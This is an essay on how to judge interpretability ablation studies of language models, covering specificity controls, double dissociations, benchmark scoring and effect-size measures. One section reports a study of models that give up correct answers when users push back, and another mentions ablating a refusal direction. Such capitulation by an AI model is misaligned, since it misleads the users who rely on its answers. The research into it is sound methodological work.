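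The contrast of 0.139 may overstate the heads' specificity. Their effect is 1.5 times as large on copying as on arithmetic, but the random sets' averages imply a similar ratio of 1.6, with effects of 0.029 on copying and 0.018 on arithmetic. If copying is the more sensitive task, any heads with large effects on both tasks will have a large contrast. The random sets are only weak evidence of this, because Huang drew them from all 144 heads and some sets included the selected heads. A better test would compare the five selected heads with others that have an equally large effect on arithmetic.

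The choice of arithmetic also weakens the test, because GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right but none of the sums. No measure can show damage to an ability that the model doesn't have. The log-probability of the right sum can still fall, but that could just mean that the model became less likely to write a number. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating mechanisms, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say that a model should generally do a task well for a mechanistic analysis of it to be meaningful. GPT-2 small also scored 0.00 on their addition questions.

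A second model, DistilGPT2, passed the same test. Its five selected heads, out of 72, had an average effect of 0.586 nats on copying but only about 0.09 nats on arithmetic. The contrast was 0.492 nats, compared with 0.023 for random sets (p = 0.001). DistilGPT2 got no sums right either, so the same doubt about the comparison task applies, but the result shows that the procedure can detect a specific effect when there is one.

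### An ablation that removed the wrong thing

Huang first audited existing code that was meant to remove a single head and found that it did not. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's heads side by side and multiplies them by a matrix, which mixes them before the result enters the residual stream. The code zeroed a slice of this mixed result.

Suppose a layer has two heads with outputs p and q, and the matrix turns them into p + q and p − q. Removing the first head correctly means setting p to zero before applying the matrix, which then gives q and −q. Setting the matrix's first output to zero instead gives 0 and p − q, which still depends on both heads.

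In GPT-2 small, the head effects from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057 across the 144 heads, and the two versions shared none of their top five heads. In DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001. A random-head control might not have exposed the mistake, because it would have run the same code. The faulty version does change the network's output, and some slices of the mixed vector presumably matter more than others, so the top five heads could still have beaten random sets. Huang's corrected code includes a test that it zeroes the requested head's values before the mixing and changes no others.

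Even the correct version sets a head's output to zero instead of to its average, and Huang notes that this could cause part of the effect.

### Equal falls on unequal tasks

A specificity contrast subtracts effects on two different tasks, so it depends on the scale. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.70 on one task and from 0.60 to 0.40 on another. The falls are equal in probability, and the contrast is zero. In log-odds the falls are

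ln(0.90/0.10) − ln(0.70/0.30) = 1.35 and ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 0.81,

so the damage now looks specific to the first task. Neither scale is the right one in general, and the contrast can even change sign. If the first task falls only to 0.78, its fall is smaller in probability (0.12 against 0.20) but larger in log-odds (0.93 against 0.81).

Matching the tasks' normal performance reduces this problem. Another solution is to remove a second property and avoid comparing across tasks altogether.

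### Why a double dissociation survives rescaling

In a double dissociation, removing property A harms performance on task A more than removing property B does, and the reverse is true for task B. The example in the table gives the probability of the right answer, with its fall in log-odds in brackets.

| Removed | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Property A | 0.70 (1.35) | 0.55 (0.20) |
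| Property B | 0.78 (0.93) | 0.45 (0.61) |

We can't tell from the bottom row whether property B matters more for task A or task B. Removing it lowers performance on task B more in probability (by 0.15, against 0.12 for task A), but lowers performance on task A more in log-odds. The comparisons within each column are unambiguous. Performance on task A is lower without property A (0.70) than without property B (0.78), and performance on task B is lower without property B (0.45) than without property A (0.55).

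These comparisons stay within a single task. If f is any function that preserves order, such as the conversion from probability to log-odds, then f(0.70) is still less than f(0.78), and f(0.45) is still less than f(0.55). We could even use a different function for each task. The same reasoning applies to the two specificity contrasts added together. If E(X, t) is the effect of removing property X on task t, their sum is

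[E(A, a) − E(A, b)] + [E(B, b) − E(B, a)] = [E(A, a) − E(B, a)] + [E(B, b) − E(A, b)].

Both brackets on the right are positive in a double dissociation, so their sum is positive on every scale, although either contrast alone may be negative.

A double dissociation also rules out the explanation that the two removals differ only in how much general damage they do. If they did, and more damage never helped either task, the more damaging removal would hurt both tasks at least as much as the other removal. A single dissociation can't rule this out. If removing property B had instead left task B at 0.58, removing property A would have hurt both tasks more, possibly only because it did more general damage.

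A double dissociation is still not conclusive. Each of the four altered scores has sampling error, so both differences need to be clearly larger than chance would produce. The removed directions may also carry something correlated with each property, and losing that, rather than the property itself, could cause the dissociation.

### Six moral directions without a random control

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, ran a version of this design with six properties. These were the foundations that Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, uses to classify moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson learned a direction for each foundation from pairs of moral sentences and matched neutral ones, then removed each direction from the language model OLMo-2 7B and measured the effect on the model's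 continuations for all six foundations.

Removing a foundation's direction damaged that foundation's continuations more than those of the other foundations. Averaged over the six foundations and 48 prompts, the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding a direction also affected its own foundation more than the others, with a gap that rose from 0.08 at a strength of 1 to 3.59 at a strength of 20.

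There were no random directions for comparison, so Reblitz-Richardson calls the evidence preliminary and says it doesn't distinguish a foundation-specific effect from the effect of removing or adding any stable direction.

That may be slightly too pessimistic about the design. Suppose the effects were generic, so that removing direction i changed foundation j's continuations by a(i) + b(j), where a(i) is how disruptive the direction is and b(j) is how easily the continuations change. The average over matching pairs and the average over mismatched pairs both weight all directions equally and all foundations equally, so the gap between them would be zero. Additive generic damage therefore can't produce the reported gap, although multiplicative damage, a(i) × b(j), could.

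With 48 prompts, the gap could differ from zero by chance, and the random directions would have provided an estimate of its spread. A researcher could estimate that spread without running the model again by reassigning the six directions to the six foundations in all 720 possible ways and recalculating the gap each time. If the true assignment had the largest gap, the p-value would be 1/720. The study uses a similar test to check whether the directions cluster into the two groups that the theory predicts.

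Even a clear pass would not show what the directions represent. Removing the care direction might affect continuations about harm because that direction carries information about words for injury or about strong emotion. By its own account, the study hasn't separated moral content from emotional content in the component that all six directions share.

### Can an intervention change one attribute and leave the rest alone?

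Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark around comparisons within the same input. (The lead author is Jing Huang; the attention-head study is by Juli Huang.) It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with at least four attributes. To test a feature that supposedly encodes a city's continent, researchers take its value from a sentence about Tokyo and patch it into the model while it processes a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The benchmark scores these two requirements separately:

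- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the source entity's value, such as "Asia".
- Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the model keeps the original value, such as "French", averaged over those attributes.

The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of the two. The table shows this percentage score for several ways of finding a feature in Llama-2 7B, on entities and on prompt wordings that were not in the training data.

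| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained for cause and isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that does nothing averages about 50. Huang and colleagues generally test on prompts that the model answers correctly, so such an intervention has an isolation score of about 100 per cent and a cause score near zero. Sparse autoencoder features and principal components average below 50, and plain DAS is only about 7 points above it. The harmonic mean that Canby and colleagues use for completeness and selectivity would give an intervention that does nothing a score close to zero. With a simple average, readers need to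 see the two scores separately.

The benchmark also shows cases where specificity may be the wrong thing to expect. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, though language and continent could be separated. Some of this could be a failure of the methods, but if the model infers a city's language from its country, a patch that moves Paris to Japan should also change the model's answer about the language. That change is a consequence of using the country rather than unrelated damage. Country also entails continent, so a patch that moved Paris to Japan but kept it in Europe would leave the model with an impossible combination.

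Isolation also depends on the layer. For the country feature found by the best method, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, while the cause score was already fairly high at layer 8. A researcher who tested only layer 8 would have found an effect on country and substantial spillover to other attributes, and might have concluded that Llama-2 doesn't encode country separately.

### Control tasks for the method itself

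A search method that can force almost any output will score well on the target task whether or not the network has a relevant mechanism. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) test for this by replacing the answers with arbitrary words. In one of their benchmark's 29 grammatical tasks, the model continues "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". Patching along a single direction from one sentence into the other should swap the verbs. They measure the effect as the change in the logit difference between the two verbs, written as a log odds-ratio.

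The control version of a task keeps the same sentences but replaces the two right answers with "dog" and "give". A singular subject has no connection to "dog", so the method shouldn't be able to produce the swap. Arora and colleagues subtract the control effect from the original effect and call the result selectivity. The table shows their averages for Pythia 6.9B, the largest model they tested.

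| Method | Effect | Effect minus control |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has almost three times the effect of a linear probe before the control effect is subtracted, but a smaller effect than the probe afterwards. After the subtraction, the probe scored higher than DAS in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. Subtraction can raise the probe's score because control effects can be negative. Comparing the methods with random directions would not have revealed the problem, since every method in the table easily beats them.

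The subtraction means something slightly different for the two methods. A probe learns to separate singular from plural subjects, and renaming the answers doesn't change that division, so its direction should stay the same. The control then tests whether this direction also moves the scores of unrelated words, so the result is an ordinary specificity contrast. DAS uses the answers in training, so it can find a new direction for "dog" and "give". Its control effect measures how easily the search creates an arbitrary connection. A high value doesn't imply that the direction found for "is" and "are" is unspecific, but it does make the effect of 9.95 weak evidence that Pythia uses that direction to choose the verb.

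Later benchmarks adopted parts of these designs. *SAEBench* (2025), which evaluates sparse autoencoders, keeps RAVEL's cause and isolation scores but averages them, so readers again need both numbers. MIB keeps the patching between paired inputs that RAVEL and CausalGym use. Its tasks are the John-and-Mary task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about an object's colour and about school science. It fixes the paired input for every example, because changing that input changes what the experiment tests. For instance, replacing a name with a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to a random name.

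One half of MIB evaluates circuits. Mueller and colleagues score a partial network C by its faithfulness f, the share of the full network's logit difference that it recovers relative to a network with every component removed. They then vary the share k of connections that the circuit may keep, and calculate

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well. CMD penalises any departure from the full network's performance, including an improvement. Both integrals are computed on one task at a time, so a component that every task needs improves a circuit's score as much as one that only this task needs. A good score therefore shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but not that it is specific to it.

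The other half of MIB tests features that should correspond to a step in an algorithm. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS performed best there, and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements on this part of the benchmark from methods with nonlinear components. Sutter and colleagues could fit nonlinear maps to untrained networks, so these improvements need a control for the method's flexibility before they count as better evidence of use.

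### When the damage should be general

Some properties should matter for almost every prediction. Every word has a part of speech, so if BERT uses part of speech to predict words, removing it should hurt predictions of all kinds. A specificity contrast between two kinds of text might then be close to zero even though BERT uses the property constantly, so it would be a mistake to treat that result as evidence against use.

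A researcher can still predict where the damage should be greatest. English has few conjunctions and determiners but thousands of nouns. Knowing that the hidden word is a conjunction almost determines it, while knowing that it is a noun leaves most of the candidates. Losing part-of-speech information should therefore lower accuracy much more for conjunctions than for nouns. Elazar and colleagues broke down their results for coarse part of speech by class, with the target word hidden. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent for some of their twelve classes.

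| Class of the hidden word | Normal | After random removal | After INLP | Drop from normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 | 77.7 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 | 73.7 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 | 65.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 | 37.1 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 | 11.7 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 | 8.6 |
| Numeral | 40.3 | 40.2 | 33.4 | 6.9 |

In all twelve classes, accuracy fell further than it did after random removal. Conjunctions lost 74 percentage points and nouns lost 9. Nouns started at 43%, so they couldn't have lost 74 points, but the difference remains in log-odds, which fell by 4.4 for conjunctions and 0.4 for nouns.

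The kinds of error also fit the hypothesis. In the examples that Elazar and colleagues inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". They then used a part-of-speech tagger to check 12,700 positions that should have held a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark. BERT filled 200 of these with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 afterwards. General damage could also lower accuracy, but would be less likely to produce so many words of the wrong class.

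Word frequency is a more serious rival explanation. Conjunctions and determiners are among the most common words in English, so directions that separate them from nouns and verbs probably also separate common words from rare ones. Removing information about frequency could therefore also turn "and" into "rotate". A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by comparing common nouns with rare ones. If BERT lost information about frequency, the damage should be greater for common nouns, whereas the part-of-speech explanation gives no strong reason to expect this.

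Elazar and colleagues also used 60 rounds of INLP to remove narrower distinctions, such as whether a word is a determiner. Accuracy over all words fell by 5.94 points when they removed the determiner distinction, 3.86 for punctuation and 1.19 for nouns, while the matching random removals lowered it by at most 0.92 points. These drops depend partly on how common each class is, and they don't show which words BERT got wrong more often. Breaking them down by the class of the hidden word would give an eleven-by-eleven table of distinctions removed against word classes. If BERT uses these distinctions separately, removing the determiner distinction should lower accuracy on determiners more than removing the punctuation distinction does, and the reverse should hold for accuracy on punctuation.

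## How large must the effect be?

Interpretability has no accepted minimum effect for saying that a network uses a property. Barez and colleagues describe recent measures of how well a circuit reproduces a behaviour as continuous scores, which are useful for ranking circuits but have no passing threshold. Some studies set their own rules. *Value Entanglement* (2026), for instance, counts a change after ablation only if significance tests against both the normal run and control attributes support it, but such a rule tests whether the change is reliable, not how large it is.

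Researchers use five main yardsticks for size:

- **Percentile of the null distribution:** whether the effect exceeds, say, 95 per cent of the control effects.
- **Standard deviations of the controls:** the excess effect divided by the standard deviation of the control effects.
- **Relative change:** the effect divided by the normal level of the behaviour.
- **Share of the attainable effect:** the effect of patching along the direction divided by the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place.
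- **A minimum fixed in advance:** whether the effect exceeds a value that the researcher chose before seeing the data.

### An example in which they disagree

Suppose a network gives "is" a logit 4.0 higher than "are" after singular subjects. A researcher decides beforehand that a drop of less than 0.5 in this difference is too small to matter. The researcher then patches in activations from matching sentences with plural subjects, once along direction A in the output of a single attention head and once along direction B in the residual stream. Patching along 199 random directions in each place has an average effect of zero.

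| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit difference | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Random directions that match or beat it | 0 of 199 (p = 0.005) | 12 of 199 (p = 0.065) |
| Standard deviations of the controls | 0.2/0.02 = 10 | 1.0/0.6 = 1.7 |
| Relative change | 0.2/4.0 = 5% | 1.0/4.0 = 25% |
| Share of the attainable effect | 0.2/0.25 = 80% | 1.0/5.0 = 20% |
| Minimum of 0.5 | Fails | Passes |

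Direction A does better on three measures and direction B on two. The results for A support the claim that this head carries the subject's number mostly along one direction, but the whole head accounts for very little of the network's choice of verb. B's effect is five times as large as A's, but about 6 per cent of random directions in the same place have as large an effect as B, so the researcher can't yet attribute B's effect to number. Reporting only one row of the table could make either direction look much better than the other, depending on the row.

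### What the null distribution can support

A percentile protects against mistaking an ordinary disturbance for a specific effect. It doesn't measure how much larger the tested effect is than the control effects, because every effect larger than all the control effects gets the same p-value.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports two results with the same p-value but very different margins over the controls. Dahiya and Blondin studied the John-and-Mary task in Pythia models early in training, when the models prefer the repeated name to the correct one. They selected attention heads that promote the repeated name and replaced their outputs with averages from sentences without a repetition. As controls, they did the same to 200 sets of other heads, matched for layer, attention pattern and strength of output. In the official 160-million-parameter model, replacing the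 selected heads' outputs raised the logit difference in favour of the correct name by 1.092, compared with at most 0.056 for any control set. In a separately trained model of the same size, the figures were 0.319 and 0.316. The p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, in both cases, because the selected heads had a larger effect than all 200 control sets.

Counting standard deviations would distinguish these two results, but the count translates into a probability only if the control effects are roughly normally distributed. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) ran into this problem with probe scores in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of why models give up correct answers. They required each attention head to score more than two standard deviations above its average score with shuffled labels. For the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, this threshold was 0.924, and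 the head failed with a score of 0.840. Yet when they took the best score among all 784 heads after each shuffle, 95 per cent of those best scores were below 0.821, so the head passed this much stricter test. Aamir and Bin Adil attribute the discrepancy to heavy-tailed null distributions. Unusually low control scores also increase the standard deviation, even though they give no reason to doubt a high score.

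The effect size also depends on which standard deviation a study uses. Gao and colleagues subtract the effect of a random vector, then divide by the standard deviation across questions, not across random vectors. They caution that the result is not an ordinary Cohen effect size. A value of 5 on their scale means that the vector works consistently across questions, not that it is five standard deviations better than a typical random vector.

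### What a relative change leaves out

A relative change is easy to understand, but the absolute change it represents depends on the baseline. Cutting a behaviour from 2 per cent of replies to 1 per cent halves it, and so does cutting it from 80 per cent to 40 per cent.

A large relative change can also come from something unrelated to the property. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B multiple-choice questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons for each question. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin between the right and wrong option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The margin also fell on rephrased questions, and by 24 per cent on ten new ones. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals changed nothing. Their activations hardly varied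 from question to question, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry information about any particular capital.

### How a part can have more effect than the whole

When the effect of patching one direction is divided by the effect of patching the whole activation, the result can exceed 100 per cent. In published results, one direction for sentiment scored 109.8 per cent, and on the CausalGym benchmark, directions trained with DAS typically have two to three times the effect of patching the whole activation.

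Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the source and target activations, and let w be the gradient of the logit difference, which gives its rate of change along each direction. For small changes, patching the whole activation has the effect w·Δ. If we split Δ into a part Δ₁ along the learned direction and a remainder Δ₂ at right angles to it, then

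w·Δ = w·Δ₁ + w·Δ₂.

A direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest of the state pushes the output the other way. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences from film reviews, a DAS direction in the last state before the output had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the entire input, so the rest of that state must have an effect of about −2.0 on the same scale. DAS left out the part that opposes the change, and the larger effect this produces doesn't show that it isolated sentiment more cleanly.

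Most of the excess comes from the training objective. DAS normally uses a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the effect grows. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A share of 300 per cent is therefore no better evidence of use than one of 100 per cent.

The share is also misleading when the whole activation has little effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found DAS effects inside the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect, as Makelov and colleagues had found in GPT-2's layer 8 MLP. Such a result makes no sense as a percentage, and it is a warning sign of a dormant path.

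Researchers sometimes report an ablation's effect as a fraction of the effect of removing a whole direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, projecting out a probe's direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1 per cent of statements. Ablating 16 sparse autoencoder features changed it on 12.1 per cent, and ablating random features changed it on 0.7 per cent. Ablating the 16 features therefore had two-thirds of the effect of removing the direction, but it left the behaviour unchanged on almost 88 per cent of statements. Readers need to know the denominator to interpret either figure.

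### Fixing a minimum in advance

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing the smallest effect of interest before seeing the data and justifying it on practical grounds. A minimum-effect test then checks whether the data rule out all smaller effects. An effect estimated at 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9, would pass if the minimum were 0.5 points but not if it were 3.

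It matters when the threshold is set, because a researcher who has seen the result can always choose one that supports the conclusion they want. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that call tools, adopted a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, so it labels that analysis exploratory.

A minimum effect size is hard to justify. A doctor can ask how much improvement a patient would notice, but a claim that a network uses a property has no equivalent benchmark. Researchers could base the minimum on a practical purpose, such as how much a developer needs to reduce an unwanted behaviour. They could also require an effect larger than any plausible mismatch between the tested intervention and its controls could produce. The second option seems more relevant to claims of use.

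### A reduction of 4.8 percentage points

Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight language models trivia questions, then challenged their answers with objections such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They counted a reversal when a model had answered correctly and then committed to a wrong answer. In each model, they looked for a direction by averaging the difference between activations before a reversal and activations before a reply to the same question that kept the original answer.

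They scored each direction by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen reversal above a randomly chosen steadfast reply (0.5 is chance). They had decided beforehand that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70. They then projected out three directions at every layer while the models answered new questions. Changes are in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

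| Model | AUROC | Questions | Normal reversal rate | Change after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

The relative fall in Qwen2.5-7B is about 27 per cent. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that only this direction affects the behaviour, and that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it has any effect.

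The comparison with Llama supports them. Llama's interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points, and the two estimates differ by 6.2 points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 11 if we treat them as independent. However, about 13 per cent of Llama's replies in this test degenerated into repetition, both with and without the ablation.

The paper's statement that removing the smaller Qwen model's direction "does nothing" is too strong. The interval for that model runs down to −5.9, so it includes a reduction of 4.8 points. The difference between the two Qwen models is 2.7 points, with an interval of roughly −3 to +8, so the data are compatible with equal effects. Whether the effect is measured in points or as a percentage matters even here, because a 27 per cent reduction from the smaller model's higher baseline would be 6.5 points, just outside its interval. But the relative effect in the 7B model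 is uncertain, somewhere between 7 and 47 per cent.

The three estimates also don't follow the order of the probe scores. The direction with the lowest AUROC had a larger estimated reduction than the direction with the middle AUROC. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with an AUROC of 0.720, could have provided a fourth point, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that run to save money. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) also suggests that a good probe score is not enough to establish a large effect. Its probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at every layer tested (AUROC of at least 0.997), yet ablating the direction at layer 8 had about one-seventieth of the effect on refusal that it had at layer 16.

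The most important gap is that Aamir and Bin Adil did not ablate a random direction in Qwen2.5-7B. Their negative control was the weak direction in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where ablation had no clear effect. They argue that this justifies attributing the 7B result to a specific mechanism, but it can't establish how often ablating an arbitrary direction in the 7B model would lower reversals by 4.8 points. Small disturbances could change the verdicts. In a preliminary test, lower numerical precision alone changed about one in ten, although such changes may largely cancel out in the average.

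Some of the evidence does count against general damage. The share of replies in which the 7B model abandoned its answer without giving another fell only from 2.0 to 1.5 per cent. However, the direction may represent a general openness to correction rather than a tendency to give in wrongly. The ablation test covered only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so it could not show whether the model also became less willing to correct its mistakes. Testing directions fitted to shuffled labels in the same model, and including questions that the model first answered wrongly, would address both problems.

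### An ablation that removed most of a behaviour

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a much larger effect and did ablate random directions. Jalal-Kamali gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests that mildly conflict with commonly trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model asked for clarification on 42 and gave a substantive reply to the rest. Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali computed the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 40, just before the reply began. Jalal-Kamali then removed that direction at all 80 layers on the other half, and repeated the experiment with the halves exchanged.

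| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for clarification, normal run | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| After ablating the direction | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| After ablating a random direction | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Replies reworded by the random ablation | 42 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

Ablating the direction reduced the rate of clarification requests by 57 per cent in one split and 78 per cent in the other. The random ablations reworded most replies but left this rate almost unchanged, so rewording replies was not enough to reduce it. The two halves of the data gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82.

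This is considerably stronger evidence than the capitulation result, but the random control is weaker than it looks. The random ablation reworded 42 replies, but that doesn't show it disturbed the model as much as the tested ablation did. The model always chose its most probable next token, so a tiny disturbance could change one word and then the rest of the reply. One random direction per split is also too few to estimate how much such effects vary. The reported p-values, 0.004 and 0.000008, compare replies to the same requests with and without the ablation. They rule out chance variation between requests, but not the possibility that some other directions would work as well.

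The direction may represent how ambiguous a request is instead of a decision to ask about it. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B, which had not written any of the replies, predicted the 70B model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the probe on the 70B model itself, so part of the signal must come from the requests. If the network uses perceived ambiguity to decide whether to ask, removing the direction would reduce the behaviour just as much as if it represented the decision.

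### Is a small but reliable effect "use" or "partial use"?

Under this field's definition of causal use, even a slight dependence of the output on an encoding counts. Someone who takes this view can accept any effect that reliably exceeds well-matched controls. A small effect may also understate how much the network relies on the encoding. In the audio study, ablating the refusal direction at layer 8 alone had a tiny effect, but ablating it at layers 8 to 15 together had 85 per cent of the effect of ablating it at layer 16. Later layers may restore what a single ablation removes, but the combined effect may also come partly from layer 15, which has a large effect by itself.

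Accuracy can also make an important component look minor. In the fully trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the output of one attention head that helps suppress the repeated name. The logit difference fell by about half, from 3.23 to 1.63, but the model still preferred the right name on 99 per cent of prompts.

The opposing argument is that statistical reliability is easy to achieve with enough trials. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with more than 11,000 paired trials, even an effect far too small to matter will be distinguishable from chance. More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct for a control that disturbs the network slightly less than the tested intervention. If that mismatch produces a 2-point difference, it could account for all of a 2-point effect but only a small part of a 30-point one. A small effect therefore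 needs both more data and better controls than a large one.

"Partial use" can mean at least three things. The network may combine the property with other information on every input, it may use the property on some inputs and ignore it on others, or the removed direction may contain only part of the encoding. An average reduction of 27 per cent fits all three. It could also come from a slight shift in every reply that changes the outcome only for those closest to the boundary. Breaking the effect down by input and measuring a continuous score alongside the yes-or-no outcome can help separate these cases.

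A percentage reduction isn't a share of a fixed total either. In a second experiment, Yavuz patched 12 neurons to make models answer a two-step question with the intermediate step, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar" for a riddle about *The Lion King*. Patching all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models. In 17 of these, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it. If each subset can produce the whole change, we can't expect their percentages to add up to 100.

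It seems best to count a small effect as evidence of use if it survives strict controls, but to state its size and measure rather than imply that the property drives the behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil come close to this in their final wording, saying that a direction is causally implicated in capitulation in Qwen2.5-7B without claiming to have found the mechanism.

### An effect in the wrong direction

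A hypothesis that a model uses a property usually predicts the sign of an effect as well as its size. Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the early Pythia model's preference for the repeated name came from a direction that encodes repetition. At the second mention of the name, a linear decoder could separate repeated names from new ones. If the decoder's direction caused this mistaken preference, subtracting it should have made the model more accurate.

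| Strength of removal | Accuracy | Logit difference (correct minus repeated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | −0.753 |
| 0.5 | 0.297 | −0.807 |
| 1 | 0.290 | −0.859 |
| 2 | 0.270 | −0.954 |
| 4 | 0.230 | −1.072 |

The model's performance got worse with each increase in dose. Random directions, a direction at right angles to the decoded one and a direction fitted to shuffled labels all left performance roughly unchanged. A test of absolute effect size alone would have counted this as a success, because the effect clearly exceeded several controls and grew with the dose. But the sign of the effect refutes the hypothesis that the decoded direction caused the mistake. If anything, the direction was helping the model avoid it.

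The evidence is limited because Dahiya and Blondin fitted the direction to the same 300 prompts on which they tested it, and accuracy at strength 1 fell by only 8 prompts. But the logit difference consistently moved the opposite way from what the hypothesis predicted. Replacing the outputs of the copying heads improved the logit difference by 0.804 in this model, so the experiment could detect an improvement.

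An average can hide effects of opposite sign. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a model told not to use a certain word. Replacing the model's late activations with those from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed, but lowered it by up to 0.15 when the model had failed. Pooling the two groups would have made the effect look smaller and hidden the fact that the instruction had backfired in the failed cases.

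A dose-response curve adds information if it includes both positive and negative strengths. Jalal-Kamali added the clarification direction to Llama's activations at seven strengths. As the strength increased from −12 to +12, the rate of clarification requests rose from 0 to 4, 16, 40, 50, 60 and 86 per cent, with 40 per cent at zero strength. General damage to the model would be unlikely to lower the rate at negative strengths and raise it at positive ones. The vectors added at ±12 were large, about as long as the median activation vector at that layer, but the rate already changed at a quarter of that length.

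A curve measured on one side, such as Reblitz-Richardson's for the six moral directions, is weaker evidence, because a larger disturbance of any kind usually does more damage. Aamir and Bin Adil suggest adding the capitulation direction as a follow-up to removing it. If the network uses the direction as they think, adding it should make reversals more common.

### Why the best layer looks better than it is

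Researchers often test an intervention at every layer and report the largest effect. Each measured effect is the true effect plus some error, and the largest is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the same problem in choosing between candidate changes to a model. When the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of K candidates overstates its true effect by an average of

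(1 − r) × s × m(K),

where s is the standard deviation of the measured effects, r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and m(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

For 32 layers, m(K) is about 2.07. If no layer has any effect and each measurement has a standard error of 1 point, the best layer will appear to have an effect of about 2.1 points. If true effects vary between layers by as much as the error does, then s is 1.41 and r is 0.5, and the best layer overstates its effect by about 1.5 points. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers tend to share errors.

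The more places researchers scan, the more chance can inflate the best score. In seven of the eight models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested, the best attention head had a higher AUROC than the best layer of the residual stream, which they attribute to choosing among hundreds of heads instead of about thirty layers. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best of 336 heads scored 0.742. When they shuffled the labels and picked the best head again, it scored 0.742 or less in 95 per cent of shuffles, so the real result was no better than the threshold for chance.

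Each probe score is the highest from any of the model's layers, and picking the highest tends to overstate it, so Llama's score of 0.710 might well fall below the 0.70 bar on new data. The 4.8-point reduction doesn't have this problem, since they chose the layer by its probe score and measured the ablation on different questions.

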